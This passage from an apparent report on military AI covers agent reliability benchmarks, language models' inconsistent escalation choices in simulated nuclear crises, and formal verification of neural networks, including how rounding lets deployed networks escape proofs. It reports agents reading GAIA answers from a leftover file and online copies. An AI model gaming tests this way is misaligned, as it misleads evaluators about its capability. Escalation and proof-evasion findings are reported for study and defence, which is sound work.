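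Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also gave it five reworded versions of the instructions, injected faults such as failed tool calls with a probability of 0.2, and changed details such as date formats and the order of data fields. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but users can't set it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of those models' variation may come from random draws, and the researchers caution that agents running at higher temperatures could be less reliable than the ones they tested.

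Overall reliability, the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steeply. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled the injected faults well, but they varied widely in how well they handled rewording. From run to run, agents were more consistent in which actions they chose than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. For outcome consistency, another possible reason is that weaker models fail the same hard tasks every time.

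The contrast between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the researchers built the overall score. On the dashboard, even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 for robustness, so robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, had little room to improve. The separate scores are more informative. Calibration clearly improved in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

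On the dashboard, the most accurate agent solved 80.0% of its tasks, but its discrimination was 0.54, barely better than chance, and its Brier score was 0.81. It would have done better, scoring 0.84, by reporting 80% confidence every time. The next two most accurate agents also scored lower than they would have by always reporting their own average success rate. A commander who sent only low-confidence plans to a human reviewer would gain little from confidence scores like these.

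In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, the newest from April and May. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, but the dashboard had no results for later models, which may be more reliable. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file left in their working directory and from copies of the benchmark online. They blocked both sources because an agent that looks up the answers can appear capable and consistent.

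### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Two agents with the same accuracy can behave as differently as A and B unless that accuracy is perfect. Some people expect agents to become reliable as they become more capable, since an agent that never made a mistake would succeed on every run and could truthfully report 100% confidence each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

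The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least for a fixed set of tasks. An agent with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96 for outcome consistency, so rising accuracy eventually forces consistency up. But commanders would probably give a better agent harder problems, on which its accuracy would be lower again. High accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee that the agent will cope with a differently worded order.

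Another objection is that variation is sometimes useful. People who ask for ideas don't want the same list every time, and an agent that tries several routes may find a way round an obstacle. The researchers agree, and suggest that users give less weight to a score, or leave it out, when it conflicts with their purpose. A planning staff might well want variety, because officers normally compare several courses of action. It can ask for several plans, or run the system repeatedly and compare the results. The two staffs at the river, however, each saw a single plan and didn't know that the system was as likely to produce others.

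### Consistency in simulated crises

Researchers have studied the consistency of models' military advice mainly through simulated crises, which have no correct answers to check against. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put a single model in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict.

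A fixed list of actions makes answers easy to compare but leaves out most of what a real adviser might propose. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) let models answer in their own words. The researchers described a crisis modelled on the Taiwan Strait, collected 20 answers to the same prompt, and used software to score how much each of the 190 pairs differed in meaning. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. In trials on ordinary questions, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. The researchers therefore treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference.

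All five models tested gave answers that differed in meaning. For most of them, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could produce more inconsistency at temperature 0 than random sampling did at temperature 1. Two staffs using perfectly repeatable software could therefore still receive different advice because they phrased the problem differently. The inconsistency score can't be used to tell whether answers differ over a minor matter, such as which diplomat to send, or a serious one, such as whether to open fire.

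The inconsistency also appears in newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varies the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios they chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

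The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. That is still far more agreement than chance would produce, since five random choices from five options would all match about once in 600 tries. But many disagreements were serious. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of the prompts, and those prompts accounted for 78% of its nuclear answers. A tester who asked DeepSeek each question once would often have recorded a nuclear threat that would not have appeared in the next run.

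The researchers used a temperature of 1 and shuffled the options before every run, so some of the disagreement might come from the order of the options. The effect was probably small, because models chose each of the five positions between about 17% and 23% of the time. The researchers also didn't put the same questions to human experts, so we can't tell whether the models are less consistent than the people they would advise. The most consistent model, Gemini, was not the most cautious. It chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model, although in only 1.9% of its answers.

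Some variation between prompts may be reasonable, since real countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes referred to those policies. Across the models, an average of 31% of answers included a nuclear threat or nuclear use when North Korea was the country deciding, compared with 10% when it was the United States. This pattern may not hold in other settings, since *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States.

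In longer simulations, models' behaviour also changes as the crisis develops. In Drinkall's simulations, a measure of the civilian harm that models accepted rose from an average of 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that both models and human participants chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but the size of the increase varied from model to model. Tests of a model's opening moves are therefore a poor guide to what it will recommend later in a crisis.

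A deadline can change behaviour even more. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) recorded the highest level of escalation that each model reached in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2's median was 175 on the study's scale without a deadline and 900 with one. Claude's median was around 850 in both conditions. Testers who ran GPT-5.2 many times without a deadline could have described its usual behaviour accurately and still badly misjudged what it would do with one.

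## Proving properties of a trained network

Running a model repeatedly shows how it behaves only on the inputs that testers chose. Formal verification can also cover untried inputs, because it treats a whole set of inputs as one mathematical problem. The program that does this, called a verifier, needs the network's parameters and a specification written as inequalities, such as the ACAS Xu rules or local robustness around a photograph.

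A verifier searches for an input that breaks the property. It writes the network as a list of equations, then adds the limits on the input and the opposite of the property, so that "the output never exceeds 1.5" becomes "the output exceeds 1.5". An input that satisfies all of these is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input within the limits.

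The set usually contains far too many inputs to check one at a time. The verifier calculates lower and upper bounds on the value of each neuron, which is one entry in a layer's list of numbers, and works layer by layer until it has bounds on the final output. If those bounds satisfy the property, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and a timeout leaves open whether the property is true.

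*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) classifies verifiers by soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true. It is complete if it declares every true property true, although this may take a very long time. Neither quality is enough by itself, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound and one that always answered "true" would be complete. A certificate depends on soundness because an unsound verifier might approve a faulty network, whereas an incomplete one only leaves some good networks without a proof.

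### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, which can be any number from −1 to 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU(z) is the usual name for max(0, z), the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The property is y ≤ 1.5. A person can see that it holds, because this network computes the size of x without its sign, which is at most 1. A verifier has to get there by a method that also works for thousands of neurons. It starts by looking for numbers that satisfy

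−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂, y > 1.5

The simplest way to bound y is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, but they can't both equal 1, because h₁ reaches 1 only when x = 1 and h₂ only when x = −1.

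A linear relaxation keeps the connection. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line between its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, leaving y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

Splitting on the sign of x works too. If x is zero or more, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x ≤ 1. If x is zero or less, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x ≤ 1. In each case the network is a linear formula, and interval arithmetic is exact. If the property were y ≤ 0.8, no sound method could prove it, and a search would soon find a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

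Some properties need both techniques. Consider the same range of x with the output

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

and the property y ≤ 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Because the network subtracts the second ReLU, the verifier needs a lower bound for it, and ReLU(z) ≥ αz is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. That gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5)

With the best slope, α = 1/4, the relaxation gives y ≤ 0.75, which is too loose to prove the property. The verifier then splits the input range at x = 0. For negative x, the first ReLU is zero, so y ≤ 0. For positive x, the first ReLU equals x, and α = 1/2 gives y ≤ 0.5. Together, the two cases show that y ≤ 0.5 over the whole range, which proves the property.

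### Why the number of cases can explode

A neuron needs a split only if its input could be either negative or positive. If the bounds show that the input is never negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if they show that it is never positive, ReLU always outputs zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* and similar work call neurons of both these kinds stable.

Each split turns one problem into two, so n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Twenty undecided neurons can produce about a million cases, and the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network could produce about 10^90 if all were undecided. A good verifier examines far fewer, because many neurons are stable and one calculation often settles a group of cases. But a wider range of inputs usually leaves more neurons undecided, which is one reason proofs about image networks tend to cover only very small changes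 to the image.

Katz and colleagues proved in the 2017 *Reluplex* paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

A logic puzzle shows the connection. Suppose that a, b and c can each be true (1) or false (0), and that the solver must satisfy many clauses such as "a or b or not c" at the same time. A single neuron can detect whether this clause fails, because

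ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and otherwise equals 0. Another small formula, x − ReLU(2x − 1), can rule out fractions, since for x between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. If a verifier can find an input that makes all these quantities zero, it has solved the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and most computer scientists doubt that any program could be.

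The theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't determine how hard a particular network will be to verify. The annual competition for verifiers includes 100 of these puzzles, encoded as networks, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner and colleagues report that four programs solved all of them in 2026.

### Solvers, bounds and branching

Early complete verifiers handed the equations to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer linear programming, the verifier gives each undecided neuron a switch d that must be 0 or 1, and describes h = ReLU(z) with four inequalities:

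h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

These four inequalities force h to equal z when d is 1 and zero when d is 0. The solver searches over the settings of the switches. To discard settings early, it first lets d take fractional values, and the four inequalities then reduce to the sloping line from the worked example.

Reluplex belongs to another family, which combines a search through cases with linear arithmetic and delays splitting a neuron into cases for as long as possible. NeuralSAT, a current verifier, also uses a technique from logic solvers to record combinations of cases that lead to a contradiction, so that it doesn't examine them again.

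Most leading verifiers now rely on bound propagation, which passes a simple shape through the network instead of individual inputs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the condition for this method to be sound: the shape at each step must contain every value the network could produce at that step. If the final shape satisfies the property, so does the network.

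Intervals are the crudest such shape. A zonotope stores each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1, so it can represent two neurons that depend on the same input. In the first worked network, the input is x = e₁. A zonotope encloses each ReLU in a sloping band and adds a new unknown for the width of the band:

h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂
h₂ = 0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃

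The e₁ terms cancel in the sum, leaving y = 0.5 + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃. This lies between 0 and 1, so the zonotope proves the property without a split. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that linear layers add no error to a zonotope and that only unstable ReLUs introduce approximation.

α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, bounds the output with linear formulas like those in the second worked network. The α in its name stands for the adjustable slopes. The verifier improves them by the same kind of small steps that developers use to train networks, and it handles many neurons at once on a graphics processor. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits neurons and bounds each branch, a procedure known as branch and bound. The β stands for multipliers that let the bounds in each branch take account of the splits that led to it.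 Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a later addition that discards parts of the input region already covered by a proof. On one type of control problem it cut the running time by more than half.

Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified, because standard versions of these algorithms keep the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) splits this data across several processors, using two methods adapted from the training of large models. This lets larger networks fit in memory but doesn't tighten loose bounds.

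### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the loss on each training image. Certified training instead bounds the network's scores over a box around each image and reduces the loss for the worst scores those bounds allow. The resulting network tends to have fewer undecided neurons and a larger gap between the right label's score and the others.

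If developers train only on these worst-case bounds, the network may become so cautious that it labels many unaltered images wrongly. One method, MTL-IBP, therefore mixes two losses:

L = (1 − κ)·L_attack + κ·L_bound

L_attack is the loss on the most damaging altered image a quick search finds, and L_bound is the worst-case loss under interval arithmetic. The developer chooses κ, between 0 and 1, to balance accuracy against ease of proof.

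Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, trucks and cats. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no change within the tolerance alters the label. The tolerance is a fraction of the full brightness range, so 2/255 means two shades out of 255. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. CNN-7 is a standard seven-layer image network.

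| Network | Tolerance | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At a tolerance of two shades, the standard CNN-7 labelled 17.5% of the images correctly but without a proof that the label would hold. Timeouts account for at most 6.58 percentage points of these. For the other 11% or so, the verifier showed that a change of two shades or less could produce a wrong label. At a tolerance of eight shades, the network labelled only 57% of unaltered images correctly, while ordinary networks label more than 95% of the same collection correctly. An armed force that insisted on proofs at that tolerance would have to accept many more mistakes on unaltered images.

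The wider network was more accurate at two shades but had a lower certified accuracy. It may not be less robust, because some checks timed out. If every timeout involved a robust image, the true figure would be nearly 75% for the wider network and 73% for the standard one. Better training is of limited use if the result takes too much computing to check. Across six networks, including two trained on another image collection, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts timed out, and those attempts alone used about 35 days of computing.

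These percentages apply only to the test images. A new image in the field has no proof until someone runs the verifier on it, which can take seconds or many minutes and may not produce an answer.

### The 2026 competition

The competition is the best public measure of what verifiers can do, because its organisers run every program on cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026, 13 verifiers entered, up from seven a year earlier. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample scored 10 points, no answer scored zero, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

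α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This doesn't mean that verifiers could settle 94% of the questions a defence ministry might ask. Researchers submit the benchmarks, often adapting networks to suit current tools, and entrants vote on which ones belong in the main track. Nearly a third of the problems came from a single benchmark of small text classifiers.

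SuperSimple, an intentionally simple entry, provides a baseline for the more elaborate methods. It searches for counterexamples and then calculates linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Violations in these benchmarks were often easy to find, but proving that none existed usually took more work.

Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN and 1,813.6 for the program in third place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The result suggests that AI tools have made competitive verifiers much easier to build. It doesn't show that a beginner could build one, because Bak has worked on verifiers for years and helps to organise the competition. Anyone who relies on these verifiers' proofs still needs a reason to trust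 the code.

The table gives the winner's results on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
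| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Progress has been clearest on ACAS Xu. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, most of them in under five seconds. Some of the gain comes from faster hardware, but the algorithms are also much better. For a controller with a few physical inputs, engineers can now check a property, retrain the network and check it again within minutes.

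VGG-16 is about 10,000 times larger, but its results need more careful interpretation. The 18 properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, with the pixels picked at random. When only one pixel can change, most neurons' values barely change, so few neurons are undecided and the network's size matters much less. The winner's 18 proofs show that a verifier can process a network with 138 million parameters, but not that such a network is robust to fog, camouflage or a new viewpoint.

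The moving-camera benchmark illustrates the same point in physical units. It uses a detailed three-dimensional map of indoor scenes to work out how each pixel could change as the camera moves, so a proof covers a real movement as well as arbitrary changes in brightness. But the movements are on the order of 0.01 millimetres, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. In the test that the US Air Force's target recogniser failed, the view changed by tens of degrees.

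Another way to describe realistic changes is to attach a second network that generates altered images from a few numbers. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks a range of those numbers. On a benchmark that uses this method to slant handwritten digits, six verifiers solved all 72 problems. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so someone still has to show that these resemble the altered images the system will receive in use.

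The traffic-sign results show that a recogniser can be accurate without being robust. The most accurate of the benchmark's three networks labelled over 96% of German road signs correctly. The 45 robustness properties tested across the three networks allowed pixels to change by between one and 15 shades. No verifier proved any of these properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

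Undecided neurons cause most of the difficulty in verifying ordinary image networks. The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates this effect by using networks rewritten to have more undecided neurons but exactly the same outputs. The top two verifiers still solved all 120 problems, but the third solved only 94. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ in how easy they are to certify, and a developer who expects an inspection has reason to choose the one that is easier to certify.

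### How far proofs reach toward language models

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG-16. No verifier can yet prove useful properties of GPT-2 as a whole, so size can't be the only obstacle.

Most language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through an operation called attention. Attention is one difficulty for verification because it multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, rather than by fixed weights as an ordinary layer does, and then passes the results through exponentials. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x times x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it ignores that both factors are the same. Errors like this grow from layer to layer. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*,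 propose adjustable linear bounds for these products, much like the adjustable slopes for ReLU.

The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel. The researchers who built them also replaced a standard normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The networks label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties allow changes of one shade out of 255. Before the competition, the researchers removed images for which they could already find a counterexample or a simple proof. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 properties within 100 seconds each. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs because the researchers had removed the known violations.

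Most of this research also concerns classifiers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) states the problem for a transformer that reads an input once and produces one score for each label. A language model runs again for every token it generates, so a proof about a 200-word order would have to cover every continuation the changed inputs could produce.

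Researchers have so far proved properties of parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculated guaranteed bounds for attention in the first two of GPT-2's 12 layers, using five text samples. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied networks that researchers attach to a language model to translate its internal numbers into readable features, such as "cultivating a pathogen". An auditor might use these features to decide whether a request is dangerous, so it matters whether the attached network matches the model. For each layer, they tried to prove that

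|H − S(H)| ≤ δ in every coordinate

for every internal state H in a set around one sentence, where S(H) is the attached network's reconstruction of H. The set was meant to cover replacements of words with synonyms. Special training reduced the guaranteed δ by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, the verifier could guarantee that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive the replacements.

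Ladner and Althoff give two reasons why this falls short of a proof about the model. First, verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so Ladner and Althoff built a new set of states at each layer instead of following one set through all the layers. The proofs for separate layers therefore don't combine into a proof for GPT-2 as a whole. Second, the model is fragile. When they replaced one word with a dictionary synonym, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases. Because the prediction does change in those cases, no verifier, however powerful, could prove that it stays the same.

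Another approach is to extract and check a small circuit, the part of a transformer that performs one task. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces parts of such circuits with short programs and uses a solver to check that the programs agree exactly with the parts they replace on a declared set of inputs. To make this possible, the researchers removed the normalisation steps and used a simpler form of attention. The proof therefore applies to one task in a modified model, and an inspector would need separate evidence that the original model behaves the same way.

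Although text consists of separate tokens, a verifier cannot replace continuous boxes with a check of every possible prompt, because there are too many prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only submit prompts and read the answers may in the worst case have to try all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens.

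Agarwal and colleagues suggest translating the transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite number of states and a numerical weight on each move between them. Computer scientists have long had methods for comparing such machines and checking their properties. The translation first rewrites attention as a network that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals. It then builds a large table of that network's outputs and compresses the table into an automaton.

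The construction covers a single-layer transformer. Its table needs a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length, so with 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, it already has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. The automaton is also an approximation, and the test comparing it with the original model uses samples and gives a result with a stated confidence. This might eventually help an inspector who can query a model but can't see its parameters, though it would provide statistical evidence, not a proof about every prompt.

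Work on larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues list ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal by Duong, Le and Nguyen for shapes suited to large GPT models, among the research behind NeuralSAT. The leading open language models are thousands of times larger than GPT-2, so methods that now work on one or two layers would have to scale up much further to handle them.

A more practical option for now is to verify a small network that screens what goes into a language model. The classifiers in the safeNLP benchmark have only 128 hidden neurons. They take a sentence embedding of 30 numbers and detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662, though some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. A military system could use a similar classifier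 to send certain requests to a human officer. The proof would cover the classifier's decision about the 30 numbers, but not the much larger, unverified language model that turns the sentence into those numbers.

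## Why a proof may not hold for the deployed system

Most verifiers treat a network's weights, inputs and sums as real numbers with unlimited digits, but the deployed network is a program running on a processor that rounds most of its results. A defence ministry might prove a property on a workstation and then run the network on a drone's low-power chip, which may round more coarsely and add numbers in a different order. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this difference between the equations and the running program the implementation gap.

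### How the order of a sum changes the result

Double precision, a common 64-bit number format, can store every whole number up to 2^53, which is about nine quadrillion. Just above that it can store only even numbers, so the processor has to round 2^53 + 1. Szász and colleagues use this for an extreme case of the order effect that makes language models' answers vary:

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

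The example is for a processor that always rounds down, but it also works under the usual rule of rounding to the nearest storable number. The sum 2^53 + 1 lies exactly halfway between two such numbers, and the usual tie-breaking rule picks 2^53. In 32-bit single precision the same thing happens at 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

Every neuron adds up many products, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. There are about 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. The numbers in an ordinary network are far smaller than 2^53, so a change of order usually affects only the last few digits. But even tiny errors can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias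 and colleagues, 2025) shows that in single precision the function's value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

### Sound for the ideal network, unsound for the deployed one

Szász and colleagues argue that soundness can mean two things. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the ideal network. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program could produce. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

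A proof may not hold if the processor adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. For example, a verifier that adds 1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53 from left to right gets 2, then 2^53 + 2, then 2. None of these steps needs rounding, so interval arithmetic gives 2 as both the lower and the upper bound, which is correct for the ideal sum. A processor that starts with 2^53 and adds the ones separately loses both to rounding, so it gets 0 after subtracting 2^53. The verifier would therefore have proved that the output is at least 1, but the deployed program would return 0. Giving the verifier more digits wouldn't help, because it would still be bounding a different calculation from the one the processor carries out.

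If the deployed program always adds numbers in the same known order, interval arithmetic that uses that order and the same precision gives valid bounds. If the order is unknown or changes from run to run, the verifier has to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find them, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

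They also tested verifiers on networks whose behaviour depended on the deployment environment. With the same weights, a handwritten-digit recogniser could label 98.11% of test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. In one case, the network switched between the two behaviours when the same graphics processor handled ten images at once instead of one. They ran eight verifiers on 100 images per network, expecting a practically sound verifier to certify none of them.

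| What the behaviour depended on | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Missed | Missed |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | Detected | Detected |
| Order of addition, harder | Missed | Detected |
| Order of addition, hardest | Missed | Missed |

The researchers attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, because some verifiers calculate wider bounds that happened to include the bad output. The hardest network never produced a bad output in the eight environments they tried, although other orders of addition would have caused one.

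### How much rounding matters in practice

Szász and colleagues designed their networks to mislead verifiers, but Jia and Rinard had already shown in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that carefully chosen images were enough. They trained two small image networks to resist deliberately altered images. For each network, they took 32 images that the verifier MIPVerify had declared robust. They dimmed each image until the network only just passed verification, then searched within the certified tolerance for an altered version that the running program would label differently. Across five ways of doing the network's arithmetic, they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

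Those images sat at the very edge of what the verifier could prove. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, checked whether ordinary images have the same problem. The certifier in this study calculates a number L, the most that the winning label's lead over another label can change per unit of change in the input. It certifies an image for a tolerance ε if

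lead > L × ε

for every other label. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at tolerances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, far too small to matter. At the usual tolerances, a search of the certified test images found none.

Murray then altered the networks' weights to make the rounding errors much larger. This lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 handwritten digits. The search refuted 24 of those certificates and 7.9% of those for the CIFAR-10 photographs. An armed force that trains its own networks can probably treat rounding as a minor problem, unless an opponent can choose inputs as precisely as Jia and Rinard did. If it buys networks from a supplier it doesn't trust, it needs proofs that account for rounding.

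### Ways to close the gap

Fixed-point arithmetic represents every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. The processor then adds whole numbers, so the order of addition does not change the result as long as the total fits in the space available. Multiplication may still need rounding, but the rounding follows a rule that a verifier can apply exactly.

The coarser network may be less accurate, and engineers have to verify it rather than the original. The three traffic-sign recognisers in the 2026 verification competition are an extreme case, because almost all their weights are +1 or −1. According to Ladner and colleagues, the recogniser with only such weights labelled 81.54% of German signs correctly, compared with 96.45% for the most accurate of the three. It also received smaller images, which may explain part of the difference.

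Engineers can also keep ordinary arithmetic but fix the hardware, the software and the order of every sum. Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind. Fixing the order slows the program down, as it did when engineers made language models repeatable. It also ties the proof to one configuration, so a new processor, a library update or a different batch size could require a new proof. The budget for a weapon that stays in service for decades would have to cover that work.

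A less rigid approach is to leave a margin for rounding. Murray's certifier calculates how far rounding could move the scores for any input within the tolerance, and requires the lead to exceed L × ε by at least that much. On handwritten digits, the share of test images that were both correct and certified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% when the certifier used extra measurements taken before deployment. Each check took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. The certifier certified no inputs for the deliberately altered networks, which is the safe result. It also certified none at 16-bit precision, and its theory doesn't yet cover special-purpose chips.

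The most direct remedy is to verify the deployed code itself. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small verification problems in the programming language C, all with known answers, and tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. The problems ranged from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers solved 11% of the problems correctly, gave wrong answers to 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The tools have improved since 2018, though not steadily. For now, this method is practical only for very small networks.

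### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and one each for CORA and the winner, α,β-CROWN. The other five verifiers had none. These counts include both false proofs and violations reported without a valid counterexample. A late bug that spoiled Agate's counterexamples explains part of its total. The counts could also miss some false proofs, which go unnoticed if no other verifier finds a counterexample.

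Benchmarks with known answers can reveal a verifier's mistakes. One is the set of logic puzzles from the previous section, half of which have a solution. Another, SoundnessBench, contains networks with planted counterexamples that standard searches are likely to miss. A verifier that claims a proof for one of these networks is wrong, even if every other verifier agrees.

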